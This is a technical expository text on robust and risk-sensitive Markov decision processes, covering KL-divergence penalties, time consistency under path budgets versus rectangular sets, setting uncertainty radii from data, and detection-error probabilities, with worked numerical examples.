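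Osogami suggested that planners can read a hard-to-interpret nested risk measure as a worst case over models, and may be able to solve a difficult robust problem with an existing risk-sensitive method.

The correspondence needs care when the planner randomises. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) writes the exponential recursion for randomised policies in a form that counts the planner's own coin toss as risk. At θ = 5, a fair coin toss between sure payoffs of 8 and 4 is then worth 5.61. Zhang and colleagues instead average over the planner's actions, because nature can't distort the coin, and the toss is worth 6. The best policy is the same under both rules, since the planner does better by taking the 8 than by tossing the coin.

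### What discounting changes

With a discount factor below 1, unrolling the penalised update for a fixed policy gives

V(s₀) = min_P E_P[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t + γθ D_t ) ],

where D_t is the divergence of nature's next-state distribution at step t. Nature's payments are discounted along with the rewards. A nat costs nature less at a later step, in present value, but the rewards it can take away are also worth less, so the trade-off stays the same at every step. The best policy is therefore stationary.

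Exponential utility of the discounted total reward leads to a different problem. Applying the variational formula to whole paths, and then the chain rule, gives

−θ log E_P0[ exp(−Σ_t γ^t r_t / θ) ] = min_P E_P[ Σ_t γ^t r_t + θ Σ_t D_t ].

Here the rewards are discounted but the relative entropy isn't, so later distortions become more and more expensive relative to what they achieve. Let w(s,θ) be the best value from state s when the current price is θ. Its Bellman equation, which Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) study in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, is

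w(s,θ) = max_a [ r(s,a) − θ log E_P0[ exp(−γ w(s′,θ/γ)/θ) ] ].

The penalty coefficient on the right-hand side is θ/γ, so it grows at every step. With γ = 0.98 it doubles about every 34 steps, so the planner becomes less cautious over time.

Suppose the planner faces the running example afresh in every round, collects the payoff in the same round, and starts with θ = 1. Under the penalised recursion, the risky action's certainty equivalent is 2.30 in every round, so the planner always chooses the safe action. Under exponential utility of the discounted total, θ rises over time, so the planner chooses the safe action for the first 94 rounds and the risky action thereafter, once θ exceeds 6.63.

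Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, showed that optimal policies for exponential utility of the discounted total need not be stationary. In an example of his, retold by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz with γ = 1/2 and θ = 1, the planner chooses between two options at every other step. Option f pays 8 one step later with probability 0.5. Option g pays 1 immediately and 8 one step later with probability 0.1. Their expected present values are 2 and 1.4, so a risk-neutral planner always chooses f. Under the penalised recursion, the planner always chooses g. Under exponential utility of the discounted total, g is better only while the effective penalty coefficient is below about 2.19. The coefficient is 1 at the first choice and 4 at the second, so the planner chooses g once and f from then on.

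That plan isn't time-consistent, because a planner who restarted the calculation at the second choice, with θ = 1, would choose g. In *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2011), Osogami objected to exponential utility on the grounds that the planner's preferences change merely because time has passed.

With finitely many states and actions, however, an optimal policy can always use one fixed decision rule from some step on. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner prove that some stationary policy is optimal whenever risk aversion is close enough to zero. Risk aversion shrinks by the factor γ at each step, so it enters this range after finitely many steps. Jaquette had already stated this result, but they found several steps of the earlier proof hard to verify and gave a new one.

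Naskar and colleagues credit Porteus (1975) with the idea of keeping the penalty coefficient θ fixed, which gives the penalised update. For processes with nonnegative rewards that eventually end under every stationary policy, they also report a bound on the difference between the penalised optimum and the best that a stationary policy can achieve under exponential utility. On the scale of exp(−value/θ), where all values lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most K(1 − γ), where K is an upper limit on the expected number of steps until the process ends. The bound is useful for short tasks, but with γ = 0.98 and K = 50 it equals 1, which is uninformative because two values on this scale can never differ by more than 1.

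### The free-energy reading

The exponential certainty equivalent has the form of a free energy in physics. At temperature T, a system occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). Nature's tilted distribution has the same form, with the planner's value V as the energy, θ as the temperature and the nominal probabilities as starting weights. When θ is small, this distribution concentrates on the outcomes with the lowest value.

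Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, write the formula as

(1/β) log E[ exp(βV) ],

which equals the certainty equivalent when β = −1/θ. From the point of view of someone who wants high values, β is an inverse temperature, and for a cautious planner it is negative. As β goes to minus infinity, only the worst outcome counts. At zero the formula gives the ordinary expectation. A positive β gives an optimist, for whom nature tilts the probabilities towards good outcomes. In the running example, the risky action is worth 8.41 at β = −0.1 and 9.35 at β = 0.1.

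The same mathematics can describe a planner with limited capacity to think. The planner starts from default probabilities for its actions and incurs a penalty of 1/α for each nat of relative entropy between its final probabilities and the defaults. Its best choice is to multiply each default probability by exp(α × the action's value) and rescale the results to sum to 1. With α = 1 and equal default probabilities, a planner who values the two actions at 8.41 and 8 chooses the risky one about 60% of the time. As α grows, that probability approaches 1. Grau-Moya and colleagues build on work by Ortega and Braun, who penalized information in both actions and observations. According to Grau-Moya and colleagues, the penalty on observations amounts to a risk-sensitive objective.

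Their own planner tilts something else. It holds a belief about the unknown transition probabilities, and nature distorts that belief instead of distorting the next state directly. Suppose the belief about the risky action's chance of success p has density 9p⁸, so that its mean is 0.9. At θ = 5, tilting this belief lowers the action's value only to 8.91, compared with 7.53 when nature tilts the outcome itself. With ten times as much data behind the belief and the same mean, the value is 8.99. As the data accumulate, the belief narrows to a single p, nature has nothing left to distort, and the planner's caution disappears. When nature tilts the next state, the value stays at 7.53 even if the planner knows p exactly. (In a discounted problem, the price in their recursion corresponds to β = −1/(γθ), because they don't discount the payment for the current step.)

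Grau-Moya and colleagues demonstrated these attitudes on a grid with some tiles whose effects the agent didn't know. When agents could choose their actions precisely, a pessimistic agent took a corridor without any unknown tiles, while an optimistic one took a corridor that crossed two. Optimism can therefore also give the agent a reason to explore, since it learns about an unknown tile only by stepping on it.

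### Distaste for risk and distrust of the model

Hansen and Sargent define risk as unknown outcomes with known probabilities, and misspecification as the unknown ways a model's predictions may be flawed. The penalised update applies to both. Suppose two planners use θ = 5 in the running example. One knows that the chance of success is exactly 0.9 but dislikes variable payoffs. The other cares only about the expected payoff but doubts that 0.9 is right. Both value the risky action at 7.53 and choose the safe one.

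The two planners make the same choices here, but for different reasons. A thousand further trials that confirm the 0.9 should reassure the planner who doubts it, but should make no difference to the one who already knew it and dislikes variable payoffs. If both then face an urn whose contents they can count, the planner who dislikes variable payoffs still has the same reason for caution, while the other has none.

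The equivalence theorems show that the two problems have the same solution when the nominal model and the penalty coefficient are held fixed. They therefore don't establish that risk aversion and distrust of a model are the same attitude. Observed behaviour may not be enough to tell which attitude produced it. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a model of household saving by Luo and Young (2010), in which consumption and savings data can't be used to distinguish risk sensitivity from a concern for robustness, or either of them from a different discount factor.

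The distinction matters most when choosing θ. If θ represents an attitude to risk, it can be set by asking people which gambles with known odds they would accept, and there is no reason to change it as data accumulate. But if it represents distrust of the model, it should depend on how far the model is likely to be from the truth, and it should rise as the evidence for the model improves. A planner who uses one θ for both concerns can't relax one without relaxing the other.

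## Giving nature one budget for the whole path, and staying consistent over time

A KL ball at every state and action lets nature use up to δ nats of relative entropy at each step. A planner can instead limit the relative entropy of the whole path and let nature choose how to divide it among the steps. This total measures how easily someone could detect the model's error from one complete run, so it is a natural limit for reasoning about whole runs. However, it can lead the planner to abandon its plan halfway through.

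### One constraint on the whole sequence

Petersen and colleagues put such a limit on the noise in a control system. If μ is the nominal distribution of the entire noise sequence, nature may choose any distribution ν that satisfies, in the form that Petersen gives in his survey,

D(ν||μ) ≤ d + E_ν[ ½ Σ_k |z_k|² ].

The constant d is a fixed budget, and the modeller chooses the signal z_k as a function of the state and control. The signal enlarges the budget when the system is driven hard, which is when dynamics missing from the model matter most. If z_k is always zero, the set is an ordinary KL ball around the distribution of the whole sequence. Nature can then make the noise at one step depend on earlier noise, even if the nominal noise is independent.

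The multiplier argument for a single KL ball carries over, with the total reward R of a path in place of the next state's value. For a fixed policy and a path budget of δ, the worst-case value without discounting is

max_{λ ≥ 0} { −λ log E_P0[ exp(−R/λ) ] − λδ }.

The first term is Howard and Matheson's risk-sensitive criterion with risk tolerance λ. The planner also maximises over policies, and the two maximisations can be done in either order. It can therefore fix a trial λ, solve the risk-sensitive problem by backward recursion, subtract λδ, and repeat with other values of λ to find the best total. If the signal z is present, each step's reward also falls by λ|z|²/2. The whole problem has only one multiplier, whereas separate balls need a new one for every state and action.

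When the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the nominal noise Gaussian, two matrix recursions solve the risk-sensitive problem for each λ. One runs forward in time to estimate the state, and the other runs backward to compute the control.

The method also works when the planner sees only noisy measurements of the state. But the uncertainty set can be much larger than the set of errors it was meant to cover. In an example from Petersen, the cost is half the square of a standard Gaussian variable, so the nominal expected cost is 0.5. If nature may only shift the mean by up to 1, the worst expected cost is 1. The smallest KL ball that contains all these shifts has radius 0.5, and over that ball the worst expected cost is 1.57, which nature reaches by keeping the mean at 0 and roughly tripling the variance.

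Over an infinite horizon, a finite undiscounted budget lets the nominal model be wrong only for a while. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment*, find that concern about the model then fades over time. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, discount the divergence along with the rewards, so the concern persists. With γ = 0.98, a discounted budget of 0.03 nats allows an error of 0.0006 nats at every step. The outer search is still over θ, the penalty per nat. If V(θ) is the optimal value with that penalty, the optimal value with budget δ is the maximum over θ of V(θ) − θδ.

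### A plan that the planner abandons

Suppose the first step leads with probability 0.5 to state B, which is worth 8. Otherwise it leads to state A, where the planner faces the choice from the running example. There is no discounting, and nature has a budget of 0.03 nats for the whole path.

A plan to take the safe action in A is worth 8 whatever nature does. A plan to take the risky action has a nominal value of 8.5. By the chain rule, a divergence of 0.06 in A adds 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 to the total, because the process reaches A only half the time. With 0.06 nats, nature can raise the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.218. The risky action is then worth 7.82, and the plan is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7.82 = 7.91. Nature can do slightly better by also lowering the probability of A to 0.489, which leaves 0.061 nats to use in A and reduces the plan's value to 7.907. The planner therefore commits to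 the safe action.

When the process reaches A, the planner solves the problem again with a budget of 0.03. Nature can raise the chance of failure only to 0.181, so the risky action is worth 8.19 and the planner switches to it. Reaching A had probability 1/2 and gave the planner no information about the risky action.

This reversal occurs for any budget between about 0.022 and 0.044 nats. The planner chooses the risky action both times if the budget is below that range, and the safe action both times if it is above. A reversal like this can occur whenever a planner re-solves a path-budget problem at every step with the same radius.

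The reversal also means the planner loses its guarantee. A planner that will switch in A is in effect following the risky plan, whose worst-case value, judged from the start, is 7.907. If it foresees the switch, it should be willing to give up as much as 0.093 in reward at the start to have the risky action removed from A.

For a fixed policy, the expression in λ has a single peak, but it can have several once the planner also optimises the policy. In the same example, the total is 8 at λ = 0, where the safe plan is best. It falls to 7.80 at λ = 6.63, where the planner is indifferent between the two plans, then rises to a second peak of 7.907 at λ = 10.8 under the risky plan. An outer search that started near the second peak would wrongly return the risky plan.

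### Two ways to avoid the reversal

The missing property is time consistency, which economists usually call dynamic consistency. It means that a plan the planner judges best at the start is still the one it judges best at later stages.

Separate KL balls for each step keep the planner consistent over time, because the limit on nature in A doesn't depend on how likely A was. With a radius of 0.03 at every step, the risky action in A is worth 8.19 whether the planner evaluates it from the start or on arrival. Nature can also lower the probability of A to 0.378 at the first step, but the risky plan is then worth 8.07, still more than 8. With a radius of 0.06, the risky action in A is worth 7.82, and the planner chooses the safe action both at the start and on arrival.

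A fixed penalty θ also works, because of the chain rule. The penalised value of a path model P is

θ D(first step) + Σ_s′ P(s′) { E_P[V after s′] + θ D(after s′) },

where V is the total reward and s′ is the state after the first step. Nature can minimise each expression in braces separately, and the planner's choice in s′ affects only the expression for s′. Raising one of these minimised expressions never lowers the total. The action that is best on arrival in A is therefore also best in the plan made at the start. At θ = 10, the risky action in A has a certainty equivalent of 8.41. Seen from the start, the risky plan is worth about 8.2, so the planner chooses it both times.

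Under a path budget the expressions don't separate, because what nature can spend in A depends on what it spends elsewhere and on how likely A is. (The previous section's planner whose θ grows over time is also consistent, provided that it continues from its current θ.)

### Enlarging the set

Economists have argued about which of these remedies is right. Epstein and Schneider set out one position in *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003), and Hansen and Sargent replied in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2022). Epstein and Schneider argue roughly as follows.

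1. A planner who doesn't know the right model should judge a plan by its worst expected value over a set of models.
2. Its judgements at different dates should be time-consistent.
3. Rectangularity over time is enough to ensure this.
4. If the planner's original set isn't rectangular, it should therefore add every missing combination of allowed one-step distributions and plan with the enlarged set.

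In the example, the original set contains the path models within 0.03 nats of the nominal one. Some use the whole budget on the first step, raising the probability of A to 0.622. Another has a divergence of 0.061 nats in A. The enlarged set also contains the model that combines these two changes, with a total divergence of 0.068 nats, more than twice the original budget. Under the enlarged set, the risky plan is worth 7.88 at the start and the risky action is worth 7.81 on arrival. The planner chooses the safe action both times, so the reversal disappears and the enlargement seems harmless.

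Hansen and Sargent accept that rectangularity gives consistency, but they reject the fourth step for sets defined by relative entropy. Their objection rests on how cheaply nature can distort what follows an unlikely event. Let p be the nominal probability of A, and suppose nature changes it to p′. If D₁(p′) is the divergence of the first step, nature can spend up to

(δ − D₁(p′)) / p′

in A. Lowering p′ uses some of the budget but makes each nat in A cheaper. As p′ approaches zero, D₁(p′) approaches −log(1 − p). If this is less than δ, some of the budget remains, and dividing it by a vanishing p′ gives an arbitrarily large divergence. This happens whenever p is below 1 − exp(−δ), or 0.0296 for a budget of 0.03. The enlarged set then places no upper limit on the divergence in A.

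| Nominal probability of A | Largest divergence allowed in A | Worst-case value of the risky action in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 7.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 5.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 3.47 |
| below 0.0296 | no limit | 0 |

In a long process, almost every particular history is unlikely. If the process starts with six tosses of a fair coin, each sequence of heads and tails has probability 1/64, or about 0.016. So a planner who enlarges a path ball of radius 0.03 lets nature choose any distribution at the seventh step, whatever the tosses were, as long as it uses only outcomes that the nominal model allows.

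Hansen and Sargent prove the corresponding result in continuous time, where the noise is a Brownian motion and nature distorts its drift. A very large drift adds almost no relative entropy if it lasts only a moment, so the original set allows a drift of any size at any single date. A rectangular set that contains the original set must allow such drifts at all dates together. The smallest such rectangular set contains every model in their framework that is absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal model over finite intervals. This means that any event over a finite interval that has zero probability under the nominal model also has zero probability under the other model.

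A variant of the example shows how this can change decisions. The first step now leads to one of 100 equally likely states, and the planner faces the same risky and safe actions in each. The first step does not affect the payoffs. With a path budget of 0.03, the plan to take the risky action everywhere is worth 8.19. Making failure certain in any one state takes only 0.01 × 2.303 = 0.023 nats, so for each state the original set contains a model in which failure there is certain. The enlarged set also contains the model in which failure is certain in all 100 states, at a total divergence of 2.303 nats. Under that model the risky plan is worth 0, so a planner using the enlarged set takes the safe action everywhere.

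That choice is inadmissible with respect to the original set, because another plan does at least as well under every model in the set and better under some. The risky plan is worth at least 8.19 under every one of those models, and the safe plan is worth 8. Hansen and Sargent also appeal to a test I. J. Good proposed in 1952, under which a minimax solution is reasonable only if the decision maker finds the worst-case distribution reasonable. A planner who limited the total divergence to 0.03 nats can't find a model at 2.303 nats reasonable.

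According to Hansen and Sargent, Epstein and Schneider distinguish the models that a decision maker considers possible from the larger set that represents its preferences. On this view, the additional models are part of a formula for consistent choice and needn't be plausible. This answers the objection that the decision maker believes something absurd, but not the objection that it chooses a dominated plan.

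The objection is decisive only against starting with a total budget and then enlarging the set to make it rectangular. If the planner instead has separate transition counts for each state and action and builds a ball from each, the set is already rectangular and the enlargement adds nothing. Chen and Epstein proposed such step-by-step limits in 2000. Hansen and Sargent agree that these limits are tractable, but point out that they exclude some interesting errors. For example, if a modeller has misjudged a coefficient that multiplies the state, the error grows with the state and no single limit covers it.

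### Keeping track of the budget, or keeping to the plan

Hansen and Sargent had earlier defended the path budget itself in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (2001), which traced the inconsistency to what the planner lets nature reconsider at later dates. If nature may choose again from the whole original set, it can assign a very low probability to the event that has just happened, and so free a large amount of divergence for the future. In the example with 100 states, a planner who allowed this would plan to take the risky action and then refuse it in whichever state it reached. The reversal in A goes in the opposite direction.

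Their remedy is to carry the unspent budget forward as part of the state. Let V(s,b) be the value in state s when nature has b nats left. Without discounting, the Bellman equation is

V(s,b) = max_a min [ r(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′) V(s′,b′(s′)) ],

where nature chooses the next-state distribution P and the future budgets b′(s′), subject to

D(P||P0) + Σ_s′ P(s′) b′(s′) ≤ b.

Nature can still redistribute its remaining divergence, but it can't change the probability of something that has already happened. In the original example, nature's worst response to the risky plan leaves 0.061 nats for A. A planner at A who assumes nature has that much left values the risky action at 7.81 and keeps to the safe one. In the example with 100 states, nature's best choice is to leave 0.03 nats for each state, and the planner takes the risky action as intended.

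When nature's best allocation is smooth, another nat has the same marginal value, λ, at every later state. A planner who fixes this multiplier as a penalty θ can drop b from the state. Hansen and colleagues use this to show that, in continuous time, the budget and penalty games have the same equilibrium decisions if the penalty matches the initial budget. With only two actions, as in this example, the decisions can differ. At θ = 10.8, the multiplier for the risky plan, the planner with the penalty takes the risky action, while the planner with the budget takes the safe one.

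Hansen and Sargent admit that carrying the budget forward requires a form of commitment, because the planner in A has to accept a figure chosen earlier. One reason to accept it is that the initial plan has the best guarantee over the models the planner considered possible, and the planner loses that guarantee by departing from the plan without new evidence. Another is that an engineer may have to settle a controller's rules before the system runs. Hansen and Sargent note that in much of robust control, both the planner and nature choose once at time 0 and never reconsider. They interpret work by Chamberlain and Knox on estimating a fixed unknown parameter in the same way, and a static nature is a reasonable assumption for such problems.

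But commitment makes the choice in A depend on things that no longer matter there. Suppose B is worth 0 instead of 8. Under a path budget of 0.03, the plan with the risky action is now worth 3.30 and the plan with the safe action 3.03, so the planner commits to the risky action, whereas it committed to the safe one when B was worth 8. The choice changes because nature now uses part of its budget to make B more likely. Once the process is in A, B can no longer occur, so it is hard to justify letting B's value decide between the two actions. The planner's caution in A also depends on how likely A was, even though the evidence about the risky action is the same.

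### A penalty around a set of models

In their 2022 paper, Hansen and Sargent combine a set and a penalty. The planner first writes down a rectangular set of structured models, which are ordinary parametric models with uncertain and possibly changing parameters. It then allows for the possibility that all of them are wrong, and penalises nature for moving away from the nearest one. They work in continuous time, but a discrete version of the update is

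V(s) = max_a min_{Q ∈ 𝒬(s,a)} [ r(s,a) + γ·( −θ log E_Q[ exp(−V/θ) ] ) ],

where 𝒬(s,a) contains the next-state distributions of the structured models.

Suppose the structured models put the risky action's chance of success between 0.85 and 0.95, and θ = 10. If the planner worries only about which structured model is right, the risky action is worth 8.5 and the planner chooses it. If the planner trusts the centre of the range, 0.9, and worries only about misspecification, the action's certainty equivalent is 8.41 and the planner still chooses it. With both concerns, the value falls to 7.71 and the planner chooses the safe action.

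This criterion is time-consistent because the set is rectangular and the penalty obeys the chain rule. It also avoids the unpenalized distortions that enlarging a path ball allows. Nature may still choose a large divergence after an unlikely event, but it incurs the full penalty θ for every nat when that event occurs. The planner can apply Good's test to the worst structured model separately, then measure how far nature moved from it.

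Passing the test isn't automatic, however. In the earlier example, with a penalty of θ = 10, nature raised the probability of a crash from its nominal value of 0.001 to 0.98, which few planners would find reasonable. The penalty removes the implausibility that comes from letting nature combine distortions freely, but the planner still has to look at the worst-case model and adjust θ if that model is absurd.

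### What the axioms single out

Hansen and Sargent's criterion belongs to a family that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini characterised in 2006. They gave axioms for preferences under which a decision maker ranks plans by

min_P { E_P[utility] + c(P) },

where c(P) is the cost to nature of choosing the model P. If c is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, this is the ordinary worst case over the set. If c(P) = θ D(P||P0), it is the relative-entropy penalty.

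A companion paper, *Dynamic variational preferences*, gives the condition on the penalty c that makes such preferences time-consistent. The penalty on a path model must equal the penalty on its first step plus the expected penalty on what follows, with suitable discounting. For relative entropy this condition is the chain rule, and for a set of models it amounts to rectangularity. A path ball fails the condition. In the example with A and B, nature can either raise the probability of A to 0.622 or use 0.061 nats in A with zero penalty, but doing both has an infinite penalty.

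Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that Savage's sure-thing principle distinguishes the relative-entropy penalty from the rest of the family. Under this principle, if two plans give the same result in some event, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that result is. The path budget violates the principle when the planner's choice in A depends on the value of B. Strzalecki's setting includes lotteries with known odds as well as events with unknown odds. Without the lotteries, choices under the penalty would be indistinguishable from those of an expected-utility maximiser with greater risk aversion.

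A drawback of the penalty is that, with discounting, an action's value depends on when the planner learns the outcome, even if it can't use the information. In a 2013 paper on the timing of uncertainty, Strzalecki showed that, among the recursive models of ambiguity aversion he considered, only the worst case over a set, such as a KL ball, avoids this dependence. Suppose the risky action pays off two steps from now, with γ = 0.9 and θ = 10. The action is worth 6.82 today if the planner learns the result when the payoff arrives, and 6.87 if it learns the result one step earlier. Discounting makes the stakes smaller at the earlier date, so a planner with a fixed θ is less cautious.

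Without discounting, Kupper and Schachermayer proved a much stronger result in 2009. Suppose a criterion is time-consistent, depends only on the nominal distribution of the final total, and responds to every loss that has positive probability. Suppose also that adding a constant to every outcome raises the criterion's value by that constant. On a sufficiently rich probability space, the criterion must then be the exponential certainty equivalent for some θ, with the ordinary expectation as a limiting case.

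The value under the path ball depends only on the distribution of the total, but the path ball isn't time-consistent. Using separate balls restores time consistency, but the value then also depends on how the process divides the uncertainty into steps. The risky plan in the example ends with 8, 10 or 0, with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. With separate balls of radius 0.03, the plan is worth 7.91 if one step settles everything and 8.07 if the process first moves to A or B.

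The theorem requires that only the nominal distribution matter, which is a weakness for a planner who distrusts the model. Suppose two coins both have a nominal probability of 0.5, but one has been tossed ten thousand times and the other never. The requirement forces the planner to value equal bets on them equally, while separate balls allow it to give the untested coin a larger radius.

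## Setting the radius and checking how cautious the plan has become

Giving each state and action its own KL ball makes the plan time-consistent, but the planner still has to choose a radius for each ball. If the nominal model is a table of observed frequencies and the only worry is sampling error, the planner can use the number of observations to choose a sensible radius. If the planner fears that the plan will run in a different environment from the one that produced the data, the radius can't be determined from the sample size, however large it is.

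### A radius from the number of visits

Iyengar sets the radius with the same large-sample result that he uses to justify the KL ball. After n trials of an action, with observed frequencies f and true distribution P, 2n·D(P||f) is approximately chi-square. It has |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where |S| is the number of possible next states. If q is the 95% quantile of that distribution, the ball around f with radius

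δ = q/(2n)

contains P with a probability of about 95%.

The running example has two outcomes, so there is one degree of freedom and q = 3.84. The table assumes a failure rate of one trial in ten at every sample size.

| Visits n | Radius δ | Worst-case value of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.192 | 6.73 | Safe |
| 40 | 0.048 | 7.96 | Safe |
| 50 | 0.038 | 8.08 | Risky |
| 200 | 0.0096 | 8.56 | Risky |

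The choice switches at 44 visits. The rule lowers the value by about √(q/n) standard deviations under the small-radius approximation, so halving this reduction takes four times as much data. The data needed also grows with the number of possible next states. With 100 of them, q is about 123, and reaching the same radius takes 32 times as many visits.

### Small samples and joint confidence

The chi-square result is approximate and can be badly wrong when there are few visits. If the true chance of failure is 0.1 and n = 10, the 95% ball contains the true distribution only 64% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from samples with no failures, which occur 35% of the time and leave a ball that contains only f. With 40 visits, the coverage rises to 90%. The likelihood region of the same radius contains the true distribution 98.7% of the time at n = 10.

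Nilim and El Ghaoui mention resampling as an alternative to the large-sample formula. The planner draws many artificial samples of size n from f, computes the divergence of each sample's frequencies from f, and takes the 95% quantile as the radius of a likelihood region. With one failure in ten trials, this gives 0.154 instead of 0.192. But if the data contain no failures, the artificial samples won't either, so the radius is zero.

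A guarantee for the whole policy also requires every ball to contain its true distribution. With 100 state-action pairs and independent errors, 100 balls at 95% all do so with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The usual correction gives each ball an error probability of 0.05/100, because the chance that at least one ball fails is at most the sum of the individual chances. In the running example, this raises q to 12.1, and the planner needs 137 visits instead of 44 before it takes the risky action. With 5,000 pairs, it needs 220.

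Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem instead derive a single region that contains all the unknown parameters with the stated confidence, so the policy achieves at least its worst-case value with the same confidence. How the planner uses such a region matters a great deal. In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, for example, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong define each weather state by which of m zones have a storm, giving 2^m states, and count past transitions between them. They set one likelihood limit for the whole transition matrix, using a chi-square quantile with one degree of freedom for each free probability, and then project the resulting region onto each row.

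With three storms there are eight states and 56 free probabilities, and the 95% quantile is 74.5. After projection, this whole amount is available to every row. Eight separate regions, corrected for joint confidence, need a quantile of only about 19.7 each, so the projected regions have almost four times the radius for the same nominal guarantee.

### Caution that adds up

Even a correct joint guarantee can be far too pessimistic about the total. Suppose the planner faces the risky gamble once in each of 100 different states, with 50 visits and a one-in-ten observed failure rate in each. With the uncorrected 95% balls, the robust value is 8.08 per gamble and 808 in total, compared with 900 under the nominal model. But independent errors largely cancel, so the standard error of the estimated total is only about 4.2, and a 95% lower bound on the true total is roughly 893. The robust value is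 nearly 22 standard errors below the estimate because it is calculated as if all 100 estimates were wrong in the bad direction at once.

If the planner instead returns to the same state 100 times, an error in its one estimate repeats every time, so a total of 808 is a reasonable pessimistic figure. The excess caution therefore depends on how many separately estimated distributions contribute to the value, not just on the length of the horizon.

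A similar excess of caution arises within a single distribution. With 100 possible next states, sampling error can vary in 99 independent directions, and a confidence region has to be large enough for all of them together. The worst-case distribution then uses the whole radius in the one direction that lowers the expected value most. In the small-radius approximation, the 95% confidence region lowers the expected value by 11.1/√n standard deviations. For a value function fixed in advance, the sample average of the next value exceeds the true average by more than 1.64/√n standard deviations only about 5% of the time, so the region is almost seven times as cautious as a bound on that one average needs to be.

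### Sets fitted to the value function

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use this slack to build smaller sets. A confidence region gives a lower bound that holds for every policy and every value function at once, while the planner only needs one that holds for the policy it will actually use. Because that policy depends on the data, they take a Bayesian approach, in which the policy and its value function are fixed once the data are observed and only the transition probabilities remain random.

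Petrik and Russell's first method keeps the confidence region but sets its radius using a posterior distribution instead of the general formula. For each state and action, the planner draws many next-state distributions from the posterior, measures how far each lies from the posterior mean, and picks the smallest radius that leaves out at most a share 0.05/(SA) of them, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The method measures distance by the sum of absolute changes in probability, but the same procedure works for a KL ball, since a Dirichlet prior keeps the divergences finite.

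The second method, which they call RSVF, fits the set to the value function.

1. Start with a guess at the value function.
2. For each state and action, compute the expected next value under every posterior sample, and find the level below which only a share 0.05/(SA) of the samples fall.
3. Build the smallest set whose worst case is at or below this level, and solve the robust problem.
4. If the set doesn't protect the new value function as well, add that function to the list and build a set that serves every function on it.

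When the loop stops, the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's true return with at least 95% posterior probability. The loop may never stop, in which case the planner can fall back on the first method's sets wherever the check fails.

Petrik and Russell first tested the sets on a single update with five next states, worth 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets for each sample size. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true return about 5% of the time. The bounds from confidence regions never exceeded it, whether they used the general formula or the posterior, so they were lower than necessary. RSVF's bounds exceeded it the intended 5% of the time.

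RSVF again gave tighter bounds than the alternatives on two full decision processes: RiverSwim, a standard test problem for learning algorithms, and a 20-state, two-action model of controlling a species' population. But its failure rate also dropped to zero. Petrik and Russell conclude that the method is still too conservative and suggest looking beyond rectangular sets. This fits the arithmetic above, since RSVF removes the excess within each distribution but not the excess from adding up separate worst cases. The bounds also depend on the prior, and the single-update test used the most favourable case, drawing its true models from the same prior that the methods used.

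### When the fear is a changed world

The chi-square rule accounts only for how far a sample of size n is likely to stray from the distribution that generated it. If a simulator generates a million transitions for every state and action, the rule sets δ close to zero, however wrong the simulator's physics is. The rule also doesn't account for changes in customers, weather or machines since old records were collected.

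The storm forecasts behind the aircraft-routing work have errors of this kind. Nilim and colleagues report that a typical forecast had a false-alarm rate of 0.75 and detected 28% of storms. For route planning, the US aviation regulator wanted a false-alarm rate of at most 0.20 and detection of at least 80% of storms. Collecting more forecasts of the same quality would give more precise estimates of these rates but would not improve them.

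Economists who study robust decisions use detection-error probabilities to choose the amount of caution. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, argue that a planner should guard against models that the available data could not easily distinguish from the nominal one. The planner picks a trial radius, or a trial penalty θ, solves the robust problem and records the worst-case model. The planner then imagines a statistician who gives the nominal and worst-case models equal prior probability, sees N observations and picks the model with the higher likelihood. The detection-error probability is the chance that this choice is wrong. It is close to one half when the two models are nearly indistinguishable and close to zero when the data would easily tell them apart.

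Let L be the likelihood of the observations under the worst-case model divided by their likelihood under the nominal model. The statistician errs if L > 1 when the nominal model is true, or L < 1 when the worst-case model is true. Weighting an outcome by L converts its nominal probability into its worst-case probability, so the average error is

½ E_P0[ min(L, 1) ].

In the running example, a statistician trying to distinguish a failure probability of 0.1 from 0.2, the value at which the two actions tie, errs about 32% of the time after 10 trials, 16% after 50, 8% after 100 and 2% after 200. A planner who wants protection against every shift with an error rate of at least 16% after 50 trials should therefore choose the safe action.

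An exact calculation is often difficult, so Anderson and colleagues also use an upper bound. Since min(L, 1) never exceeds √L, the average error for independent observations is at most

½ ( Σ_i √(P(i) P0(i)) )^N.

For 50 trials this gives 0.30, nearly twice the true figure. The calculated value falls exponentially as N grows, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but a planner who can simulate should estimate the error directly.

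In the simplest case that Anderson and colleagues consider, the distorted model adds a constant to the mean of the Gaussian noise each quarter. With 200 quarters of data, the probability of error in telling the two models apart is 24% for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations (0.005 nats per quarter), 7.9% for a shift of 0.2 (0.02 nats), and 0.2% for a shift of 0.4 (0.08 nats). They regard shifts somewhat below 0.2 as hard to detect and a shift of 0.4 as easy. In a model of household saving, where the distortion varies with the state, they estimated the error probabilities from 1,000 simulated histories and found similar values, with 5.4% where the simple case gives 7.9%.

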